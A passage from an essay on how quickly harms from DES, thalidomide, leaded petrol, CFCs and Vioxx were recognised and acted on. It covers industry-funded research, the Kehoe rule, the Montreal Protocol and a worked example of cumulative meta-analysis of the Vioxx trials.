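Dodds's early suspicion does little to change this. The European Environment Agency distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, in which people do not know what to look for, and gives rare cancers as an example of the surprises that ignorance produces. Researchers in the 1940s could have investigated the uncertainty over whether DES might cause cancer in the women who took it. But doctors then had no reason to check for the cancer it could cause in a daughter two decades after she was exposed in the womb.

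Doctors did have good evidence from 1953 that DES did not work. Patients lose almost nothing by giving up an ineffective drug, so under the Hand formula even a slight and unspecified risk was enough reason to stop prescribing it. If American doctors had stopped by the end of 1959, they would have spared 110,000 to 176,000 girls from exposure over the next 11 years, on Heinonen's most likely figures. At one case per 1,000, that comes to 110 to 176 cancers, plus a larger number of women with fertility problems.

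### Recognition and response lags for the two drugs

The dates below are given separately for each problem, because a single figure for each drug would hide most of the differences. The date in brackets after each recognition lag is roughly when doctors generally accepted the harm, which for thalidomide was later than the first credible evidence. The response lag for DES's lack of benefit starts with the 1953 trial, which was sufficient reason to act. The trial was not strictly an early warning, since Dieckmann reported no harm.

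| Problem | Wide use begins | First credible evidence | Action | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: nerve damage | Late 1957 | October 1959 (Voss) | May 1961, move to prescription only in Germany | About 3½ years (to May 1961, with 1,300 cases known) | 19 months |
| Thalidomide: birth defects | Late 1957 | June 1961 (McBride) | November 1961, withdrawal in Germany | About 4 years (to November 1961) | 5 months |
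| DES: no benefit | 1947 | November 1953 (Dieckmann) | November 1971, FDA advice against use in pregnancy | No clear date | 18 years |
| DES: cancer in daughters | 1947 | April 1971 (Herbst) | November 1971, FDA advice against use in pregnancy | 24 years (to 1971) | 7 months |

Some of these starting points are debatable. Three cases in Sydney were thin evidence, and if we count from Lenz's letter instead, the response to the birth defects took two weeks. With either date, companies and regulators acted within months once a doctor had connected a drug to a shocking injury in children. They took much longer to act on nerve damage, which the manufacturer could deny or play down, and longest to act on a treatment that didn't work.

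The DES cancer took 24 years to recognise, mostly because of its latency. Thalidomide's harm took four years to recognise, which latency cannot explain, because the victims were born about eight months after exposure. Part of the delay arose because sales were small at first and grew rapidly only in 1959. The rest arose largely because there was no post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of reports of harm after a product is in use. Individual doctors saw one or two malformed babies each, and nobody was routinely matching such births with the drugs the mothers had taken. Weidenbach did not establish until 1965 that the mother in his 1959 case had taken Grippex.

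## Leaded petrol and CFCs, one danger foretold and one unforeseen

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors, played a leading part in creating both leaded petrol and CFCs, the gases that later damaged the ozone layer. The chemical company DuPont manufactured both, and they went on sale in the United States within about eight years of each other. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but nobody described the danger of CFCs until companies had been selling them for more than forty years. Because the two products had so much else in common, comparing them is a good way to test how much a verdict should depend on what people could have known.

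### Tetraethyl lead and the deaths of 1924

Engines of the early 1920s often "knocked" when the fuel in the cylinder exploded too abruptly. This prevented engineers from raising the compression, which would have got more work out of each gallon. In 1921 Midgley's team found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knocking. The leaded fuel went on sale on 1 February 1923, and a new company, the Ethyl Corporation, soon took over its marketing under a name that left out the word "lead".

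William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, had already warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922. His letter, described in *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), reported several very serious cases of lead poisoning in early production and predicted that lead dust would hang near the ground in busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman about the risk to the public, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect. The following year, Midgley took a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

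General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, and with each contract the companies gained more control over how the results were reported. In September 1923 the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 General Motors had the right to comment on manuscripts, and two months later Ethyl got the right to approve them.

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers handling tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died from exposure to it. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. At least six more men died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that the fuel posed no danger to the public. Two Harvard professors,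 Cecil Drinker and David Edsall, criticised the study as inadequate.

### The conference of May 1925

The dead men had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, so their deaths proved little about the traces of lead in exhaust fumes. Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925 to consider both dangers, and Ethyl suspended sales about two weeks before it. The U.S. Public Health Service published the speakers' remarks in *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925).

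Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets and used the results to estimate how much lead people would inhale. If all the lead in the petrol left through the exhaust, a person in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram in ten hours, and a garage worker about 2.5 milligrams. According to the toxicologist Kobert, 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson also expected 999 in 1,000 ordinary doctors to miss a mild case. In the hat-making town of Danbury, Connecticut, doctors had failed to recognise mercury poisoning in men whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

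Henderson's most famous prediction was that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), say he gave this warning at the conference, but it does not appear among his remarks in the printed proceedings.

Henderson's estimate of the dose was much too high. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. Someone breathing it for ten hours would have inhaled less than a fiftieth of what he had calculated, though the air beside heavy traffic would have contained more lead. He was right that almost everyone would be exposed and that doctors would not notice the effects, but the harm was not the classical lead poisoning he and his colleagues knew.

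Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading experts on lead, argued against leaded petrol without relying on any estimate of the dose. She knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even with medical supervision and a conscientious employer. A factory owner could at least control conditions in the factory, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She asked the chemists to find a substitute, citing a varnish that British factories had used on warplanes in 1916. It made about 92 workers ill and killed 12 of them, and British chemists replaced it in 1917, in the middle of the war.

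Tetraethyl lead also had substitutes. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, and he praised the fuel to other engineers. But it was expensive, since alcohol made from farm waste would have cost about two dollars a gallon. By April 1925 Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, were claiming that there was no known alternative to lead. *Ethyl lead gas history*, by the historian Bill Kovarik, describes this claim as false. About two dozen other industrial countries were routinely using other additives, mostly alcohol. Giving up lead would have been costly, but it would not have meant giving up the modern car.

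Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that would make the world's oil go much further, and said the company could not abandon it merely because of fears. Most of the public health specialists also thought a ban required proof of harm, according to Rosner and Markowitz. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, who was also a consultant to Ethyl, though few people knew it, argued that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal some poisonings.

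At the conference's request, Cumming appointed a committee of seven experts, which reported in January 1926. Its investigators had examined 252 men in Ohio. Most were drivers and garage workers, some of whom had used leaded petrol for about two years and some not at all. The other 61 worked in factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character", and urged Congress to pay for further studies. The Public Health Service never carried them out, and sales resumed in June 1926.

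### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors had hired in 1924, promised the conference that Ethyl would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anybody could show an actual hazard from it or its exhaust. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions. Alan Loeb, who studied the episode in the 1990s, called this the Kehoe rule. Under it, a product stays on sale until its critics prove that it does harm.

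Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, proposed the opposite at the same meeting. He calculated that if all the petrol Americans burned were leaded, it would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year, and said somebody must first prove that this would not poison people. (By the 1970s, the American total was between 200,000 and 270,000 tons, depending on the estimate.) Aub's position matches the stronger version of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the producer.

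The Kehoe rule has some merit. As an industry spokesman, J. F. Cole, pointed out in 1975, nobody can prove that a substance has no harmful effects at all. New products also attract mistaken accusations. Kehoe, for example, described a filling-station worker whose dentist had blamed leaded petrol for what turned out to be an ordinary gum infection.

But the rule protects the public only if somebody with no stake in the answer is looking for harm. Nriagu (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that without such independent research, the rule still gives the right answer if the product is safe, but proving that a product is dangerous may take decades. In the meantime, the company continues to sell it and the public bears the injuries.

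For about forty years, nearly all the research on leaded petrol came from its makers. In 1922 they asked Henderson and other scientists to investigate it, but dropped the plan when the scientists insisted on working independently. After 1926, Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors provided $130,000 to set up the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe directed it and was also Ethyl's medical director. The lead industry paid all but one dollar a year of his salary. Kehoe wrote that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe exposure to lead.

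Kehoe's main scientific argument was that lead occurs naturally in the human body. He found it in people who had never been near leaded petrol, first in Ohio and later in a farming village outside Mexico City. Aub disputed this in 1925 because his methods had detected no lead in the stools of people without known exposure. Kehoe was right that lead was present in nearly everyone, but he wrongly concluded that a level so common must be natural, and that a natural level must be harmless.

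### Patterson, Needleman and the end of leaded petrol

The geochemist Clair Patterson found this mistake while working on a different problem. He had dated the Earth at 4.5 billion years by measuring lead in minerals, which required him to exclude the lead that contaminated his laboratory and samples. This led him to ask how much of the lead in the environment came from human activity. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people would in an uncontaminated world. Needleman and Gee report the figure from Patterson and his colleagues' work as about 600 times. Patterson also estimated that pre-industrial air had contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, compared with more than 1 microgram in American cities, a 2,000-fold rise.

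Kehoe reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it in public. Patterson later lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. His figures showed contamination but did not prove that it harmed anyone, so they did not meet the test Kehoe had set in 1925.

Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician, provided much stronger evidence of injury. His team collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children with no diagnosis of lead poisoning. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (1979) compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The children with more lead did worse on an intelligence test and on measures of attention and speech processing, and none of the 39 other variables the team examined explained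 the differences.

The gap in IQ was about 5 points. Industry dismissed it as small, but a shift of that size across a whole population roughly doubles the number of people with severe intellectual disability and halves the number who are exceptionally gifted. The study was observational, and Needleman describes his own work in the chapter he wrote with Gee. But later research supported the finding and detected effects at about 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. In the 1960s, American health officials considered a child's level elevated only if it reached 60.

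The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in December 1973, before Needleman's result. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and in 1976 an appeals court upheld the order, ruling that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". Carmakers also needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the platinum inside catalytic converters. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would fit the converters to its new cars.

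Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, describes the same close relationship between petrol lead and blood lead in national blood surveys. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, nearly 99 years after Clark's warning. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

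### Why CFCs passed their safety tests

In 1928 Kettering asked Midgley to find a safer refrigerant for Frigidaire, the refrigerator maker owned by General Motors. Refrigerators then used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all poisonous. Methyl chloride, which has little smell, had killed people in Chicago when it leaked into their homes. Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne looked for a gas that boiled at the right temperature and was neither poisonous nor flammable. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that DuPont later sold as Freon-12.

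They tested the first batch on a guinea pig, which was unharmed. A second batch killed the animal that breathed it, because an impure ingredient had produced the poison gas phosgene. Only one of their five bottles of that ingredient was pure, and they had happened to open it first. Midgley later wondered whether they would have continued if the first guinea pig had died.

The Bureau of Mines then ran a longer test. R. R. Sayers, who had overseen its work on leaded petrol, took part. Dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs breathed air containing 20% of the gas several hours a day for weeks and showed little sign of harm. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in April 1930, Midgley filled his lungs with the gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

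The safety tests on CFCs covered the dangers people then associated with refrigerants, such as poisoning, fire and explosion, all of which threaten people near the gas. CFCs passed because they react with almost nothing, but this also allowed them to survive in the atmosphere for decades and eventually reach the ozone layer. More thorough testing of the same kind would have made CFCs look even safer.

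Replacing the old refrigerants with CFCs also saved lives. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, plastic foam and cleaning fluids, and by the early 1970s the world was producing nearly a million tonnes a year.

### Molina and Rowland's mechanism

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock used a very sensitive detector of his own invention to look for CFCs in air over the Atlantic. He found one of them, CFC-11, in every sample, in amounts that suggested that most of what companies had ever produced was still in the air. Lovelock and two colleagues wrote in 1973 that the compounds posed no conceivable hazard. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. He and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his group, published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

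1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases in the lower atmosphere, so they remain there for decades and slowly mix upwards.
2. Above most of the ozone layer, they meet short-wavelength ultraviolet light that ozone blocks lower down. The light splits the molecule and releases a chlorine atom (Cl).
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
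4. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule. A single atom can destroy about 100,000 of them before it ends up in a more stable compound. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer would mean more cancers. Waiting for proof would add to the damage, because the gases already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades after production stopped.

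### Acting before anyone had measured the harm

In 1974 nobody had observed a loss of ozone due to CFCs. Over the next two years, instruments on balloons found CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains most of the ozone. These findings confirmed steps in the proposed mechanism, but still nobody had observed the damage itself. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. The United States then banned CFCs in most spray cans from late 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar measures. Manufacturers had cheap substitutes for spray cans, including pump sprays and hydrocarbon gases.

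DuPont opposed broader controls and, much as Kehoe had, promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. Scientific uncertainty gave the company's position some support. The academy raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to 16.5% in 1979, then lowered it to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. Meanwhile, growing use in refrigeration, foam and cleaning brought world production back to about its 1974 level.

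In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this "ozone hole". Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause in their 1974 paper, but they expected a gradual loss high in the stratosphere, whereas most of the Antarctic loss took place lower down and within a few weeks each spring. Scientists later worked out that the most visible damage came from a process the two had missed, in which icy clouds in the polar winter convert stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight quickly breaks apart.

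Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. The ozone hole had added urgency, but researchers had not yet agreed on its cause, and negotiators based the cuts mainly on models of future ozone loss. On the day of the signing, a NASA research aircraft over Antarctica recorded ozone falling sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, which was the strongest evidence yet that chlorine was causing the hole. The results became public two weeks later.

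In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out, which industrial countries had to finish by 1996.

Governments had therefore restricted one large use of CFCs based on a model and a few supporting measurements, and agreed to halve the rest before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole. The ban on spray cans would have cost little if the model had been wrong. The Montreal cuts would have cost more, but they were gradual, and the treaty required regular reviews of the evidence.

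### What decision-makers could have known

In 1925 nobody could have known that traces of lead would lower children's IQ, and allowing leaded petrol to be sold for a trial period was defensible. But the companies and the Public Health Service knew that lead accumulates in the body, that most of the population would breathe it, and that the government's own committee considered two years of exposure too short to settle the question. They then left the follow-up studies to the sellers.

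The main tools for a study like Needleman's already existed. Aub was measuring lead in human bone, with some difficulty, and American schools were using IQ tests. In 1943 the doctor Randolph Byers reported lasting behavioural problems in children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning. "They should have known" is a fair criticism, because experts had told them what to investigate and they did not arrange an independent investigation.

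The same criticism would be unfair to Midgley and his colleagues in 1930. To predict the damage from CFCs, they would have had to know that the gases accumulated in the air, rose into the stratosphere, broke up there and released chlorine that repeatedly destroyed ozone. The first theory of how the ozone layer forms appeared only that year, and no instrument before the late 1950s could have detected CFCs at such low concentrations. The European Environment Agency accepts that the danger came as a surprise, but notes that some people think important clues were missed. One possible clue is a 1934 laboratory study by the British chemists Norrish and Neville of how chlorine breaks down ozone in light. It described one step of the mechanism, but nobody then had a reason to connect it with CFCs.

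The table uses the same measures as the one for thalidomide and DES. The response lag for leaded petrol is measured from Clark's letter, and would be about three years shorter if measured from the conference.

| Problem | Wide use begins | First credible warning | Action | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | October 1922 (Clark) | December 1973, EPA phase-down order | About 55 years (to the late 1970s) | 51 years |
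| CFCs in spray cans | 1940s | June 1974 (Molina and Rowland) | Late 1978, US ban | About 40 years (to 1988) | 4 years |
| CFCs in all uses | 1930s | June 1974 (Molina and Rowland) | September 1987, Montreal Protocol | About 55 years (to 1988) | 13 years |

Leaded petrol and CFCs as a whole have almost the same recognition lag, even though only the danger of lead was predictable. A long recognition lag is therefore poor evidence of negligence. The response lags differ greatly. Who did the research and who had to prove what were more important than the speed of the harm, which cannot explain the difference because CFCs acted at least as slowly as lead. University scientists discovered the danger of CFCs, and government agencies paid for much of the work that followed.

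### Fressoz's argument that societies often knew the risks

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *L'Apocalypse joyeuse* (2012), published in English as *Happy Apocalypse*, that people have often knowingly adopted dangerous technologies. He found long public disputes in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century France and Britain over smallpox inoculation, chemical factories, gas lighting and steam engines, in which opponents often described the dangers well. These disputes took place long before the late twentieth century, when sociologists such as Ulrich Beck had suggested that industrial societies first began to reflect on the risks they create. Fressoz thinks historians need to explain how these societies overcame their own objections, a process he calls "disinhibition". He attributes it to measures such as safety standards, official expert opinions and compensation, which acknowledged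 a risk while allowing the activity to continue.

One of his examples is the regulation of French factories. Before the Revolution, the Paris police could move or close a workshop if its fumes seemed to threaten the neighbours' health. An 1810 decree instead required dirty or dangerous factories to get a permit. Once a factory had one, its neighbours could claim damages in court but had little chance of closing it.

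The American decision of 1926 fits this pattern. The Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, and Ethyl readily agreed, which removed the pressure for legal regulation. Some of the people involved knew what they were accepting. Shortly before the conference, Hayhurst wrote privately that he agreed with a colleague that lead had no place in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

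Fressoz's argument has limits. His cases have the same selection problem as the histories of disasters, since he studied technologies that became controversial and then spread. Someone can also know that a product is dangerous without knowing how many people it will injure, and even Henderson's estimate of the dose from leaded petrol was far off. CFCs before 1974 do not fit the argument because nobody knew of a risk to accept. Ignorance explains most of that delay, and earlier research on the upper atmosphere might have shortened it. More research on leaded petrol would have helped only if someone other than Ethyl had controlled it and the government had been willing to act on the results.

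## Vioxx and the date at which the evidence was sufficient

The American drug company Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Merck tested it in dozens of randomised trials, so researchers could later add up the heart attacks in the order the results arrived and estimate when the danger became visible. This is a more exact check than we have for thalidomide or leaded petrol, where deciding when people should have acted depends largely on how a historian reads a few letters and case reports.

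### From approval to withdrawal

Older painkillers for arthritis, such as naproxen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and also makes blood platelets less likely to form clots. Merck designed rofecoxib (Vioxx) to block only COX-2 and so spare the stomach. The FDA approved it on 21 May 1999.

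Merck was already comparing Vioxx (rofecoxib) with naproxen in a large trial called VIGOR. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results. The 8,076 patients had rheumatoid arthritis and took one of the two drugs for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib dose was 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. The paper presented this as a lower rate with naproxen and did not raise the possibility that rofecoxib was causing heart attacks.

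The published figures were also incomplete. According to *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), they included 4 heart attacks on naproxen but only 17 of the 20 on rofecoxib. An internal memorandum showed that at least two of the original paper's authors had known about the other three four and a half months before publication. Including them raised the relative risk (the risk on rofecoxib divided by the risk on naproxen) from 4.25 to 5.00. On the full count, giving 1,000 such patients rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would have led to about 24 fewer stomach and upper-bowel events and about 6 more heart attacks.

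Merck's explanation was that naproxen had protected the heart. Moan (2005), writing for Merck's Norwegian subsidiary, gave the reasoning in *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?"). Naproxen taken strictly twice a day almost completely stops platelets from clumping, as low-dose aspirin does, while rofecoxib has no such effect. In other trials, people on rofecoxib had had about as many cardiovascular events as people on a placebo. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show alone whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. Turner and Tramèr (2005), in *Authors' reply*, blamed the lack of a placebo group for the "ambiguity and inaction" that followed.

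The placebo-controlled trial APPROVe eventually settled the matter. It was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel growths from coming back, and 2,586 people took either 25 mg a day or a placebo for up to three years. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92.

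Merck received the APPROVe results on 23 September 2004 and withdrew the drug a week later. In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol (2004) reported that more than 80 million patients had taken it by then and argued that heeding the earlier warning signs could have prevented the disaster. Merck took one week to respond if we count from the APPROVe results, but four and a half years if we count from March 2000, when it told regulators about VIGOR.

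### How cumulative meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation each time a new trial's results are released, using only the trials available by then. Later results therefore cannot affect the estimate for an earlier date, although hindsight can still influence which trials and harms analysts choose to count.

The standard calculation, called inverse-variance pooling, goes as follows:

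1. For each trial, calculate the relative risk, *RR*, and take its natural logarithm, so that a doubling and a halving of risk are equally far from zero.
2. Estimate the variance, *v*, of that logarithm, which measures how far chance could have moved it. For rare events *v* ≈ 1/*a* + 1/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of heart attacks in the two groups.
3. Give each trial the weight *w* = 1/*v*, so that trials with more heart attacks count for more.
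4. Calculate the weighted average: ln *RR*(pooled) = Σ(*w* × ln *RR*) / Σ*w*.
5. Add and subtract 1.96/√Σ*w* to get the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, and convert the results back from logarithms.

The table applies this to three invented trials, each with two groups of equal size.

| Year | Heart attacks (drug v. comparison) | Trial's relative risk | Weight | Pooled relative risk so far | 95% confidence interval |
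|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 v. 3 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 to 8.00 |
| 2 | 9 v. 5 | 1.80 | 3.2 | 1.87 | 0.79 to 4.42 |
| 3 | 14 v. 6 | 2.33 | 4.2 | 2.07 | 1.09 to 3.91 |

None of these trials is convincing by itself. Even the third has an interval of 0.90 to 6.07, which includes 1, the value for no difference in risk. The pooled interval first excludes 1 in year 3. Blaming the manufacturer for keeping the drug on sale in year 1 would rely heavily on hindsight, but blaming it for doing so from year 3 onwards would not.

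### The evidence at the end of 2000

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) published *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, a cumulative meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials in people with arthritis or back pain. They dated each result by when it was first submitted to the FDA, presented at a major conference or published. Their method allowed for real differences between trials, but they found no sign of variation beyond chance.

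Before VIGOR, the trials had recorded only 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and showed no evidence of extra risk. VIGOR added 24 more. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). A year later it was 2.24. Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

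They also tested Merck's explanation, which was that naproxen had prevented heart attacks in the comparison group. In 11 observational studies, people taking naproxen had on average 14% fewer heart attacks. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole fivefold difference in VIGOR.

That comparison relies partly on hindsight, because ten of the 11 studies appeared in 2002 or later. Chance could also have exaggerated the difference in VIGOR. Even if rofecoxib did no harm, naproxen could have produced a ratio of 1.68, the lower end of the confidence interval, by preventing 40% of heart attacks, so Merck's explanation was still possible in 2000. It was much harder to defend by the end of 2002, when seven of the 11 studies had been published.

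### Which trials to combine

Merck called the analysis "not comprehensive or new" and objected that it left out two important studies, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. Moan argued that the analysis improperly combined data, and cited the Swedish drug regulator, which had found no controlled data before APPROVe suggesting that rofecoxib carried a higher risk of heart attack than placebo.

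The results for each comparison lend some support to this objection. The relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen and 1.55 against other painkillers, but only 1.04 against placebo, with a confidence interval of 0.34 to 3.12. Jüni and colleagues combined all three because the differences between them could have been due to chance.

The statistician Stephen Senn, who regularly advises drug companies, rejected that justification. He explains in *Overstating the evidence* (2009) that the pooled result shows only that rofecoxib differed from at least one of the comparison treatments, which might have been naproxen alone. Failing to detect a difference between naproxen and placebo does not prove that they carry the same risk. If it did, a company with plenty of data showing that its drug beats one rival could run a small, inadequate trial against a second rival, find no clear difference between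 the two comparisons, and claim to have beaten both.

Senn did not think this excused Merck. In VIGOR, patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but more heart problems than patients on naproxen, and Senn argued that patients should have been told about that trade-off from 2000, whatever its cause.

A later analysis avoided the problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. Merck's chief executive had told a US Senate committee in November 2004 that earlier trials showed no difference in heart risk between Vioxx and placebo. ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall* describes how a group led by Joseph Ross tested this claim with data from 30 trials and 20,152 patients, including unpublished results. The group counted deaths from any cause as well as clotting events:

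| Data up to | Relative risk against placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

The estimate fell as data accumulated, so the figure for 2000 probably exaggerated the danger, but the evidence of some danger grew stronger. Merck replied in *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'* (The Irish Times) that the researchers were paid consultants to lawyers suing the company and had used unreliable methods. The researchers' financial interest is a good reason to check their work, but it does not show that the figures are wrong.

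In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. The company did not promptly give this analysis to the FDA. In July it submitted figures calculated by a different method, which showed 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo.

### Whether an analyst in 2000 would have done this

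Researchers had thought of pooling the heart data before Vioxx was withdrawn. The VIGOR investigators had arranged for independent committees to assess cardiovascular events for a future meta-analysis. Merck researchers published their own pooled analysis in 2001, but found no extra risk compared with placebo.

The choice of which harm to analyze is more open to hindsight. In the trials that Jüni and colleagues combined, rofecoxib doubled the risk of heart attacks, but the relative risk was 1.02 for strokes and 0.79 for cardiovascular deaths. VIGOR would still have given an analyst in 2000 an obvious reason to look at heart attacks, but it also supplied nearly half of the heart attacks used to test the suspicion that rofecoxib caused them. Removing VIGOR from the pool with the formula above leaves a relative risk of roughly 1.5 at the end of 2000, with an interval of about 0.7 to 3.3, so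 the other trials were compatible with a serious danger but could not confirm one.

Testing the data after each new trial also makes an alarming result more likely to occur by chance. Methods such as trial sequential analysis correct for this, but *Statistical Multiplicity in Systematic Reviews of Anaesthesia Interventions* found that only 5 of 86 reviews had addressed multiple testing in any way. For rofecoxib, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance was 0.010 at the end of 2000. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The result would meet the threshold of 0.0125 for one test a year from 1997 to 2000, but not the threshold of about 0.004 for a test after each of the 13 comparisons available by then. This correction is too strict here because each test reuses most of the earlier data.

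Patients' medical records do not establish the date either. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks in European records from the third quarter of 2000. But *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found a statistically significant increase in major cardiovascular events in British records only after the drug had been on the market for three years.

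The date also depends on which action by Merck or the FDA the evidence had to justify. The VIGOR results were enough to justify a clear warning to patients in 2000, even if naproxen was protective. The case for withdrawal was weaker then, because rofecoxib reduced bleeding and nobody had shown that it was worse than placebo. By April 2002 the placebo-controlled trials pointed to harm, and patients had other painkillers. Withdrawal then would have come almost two and a half years earlier than it did.

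Ordinary patients also faced a greater risk from rofecoxib than people in the trials. Jüni and colleagues estimated one extra heart attack for every 556 trial patients who took the drug for a year. Among patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, more than 40% of whom had a history of cardiovascular disease, they estimated one for every 70.

### What the method requires

Merck never changed the compound in Vioxx, so a heart attack in a 1998 trial was evidence about tablets sold in 2003. AI models change often, so adding up their results over several years makes much less sense.

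The trials also need to be similar enough to combine. The rofecoxib trials varied in dose, patients and length of treatment, but the dispute was mainly about the comparison treatments. An analyst can reduce this problem by deciding which comparisons to pool before seeing the results.

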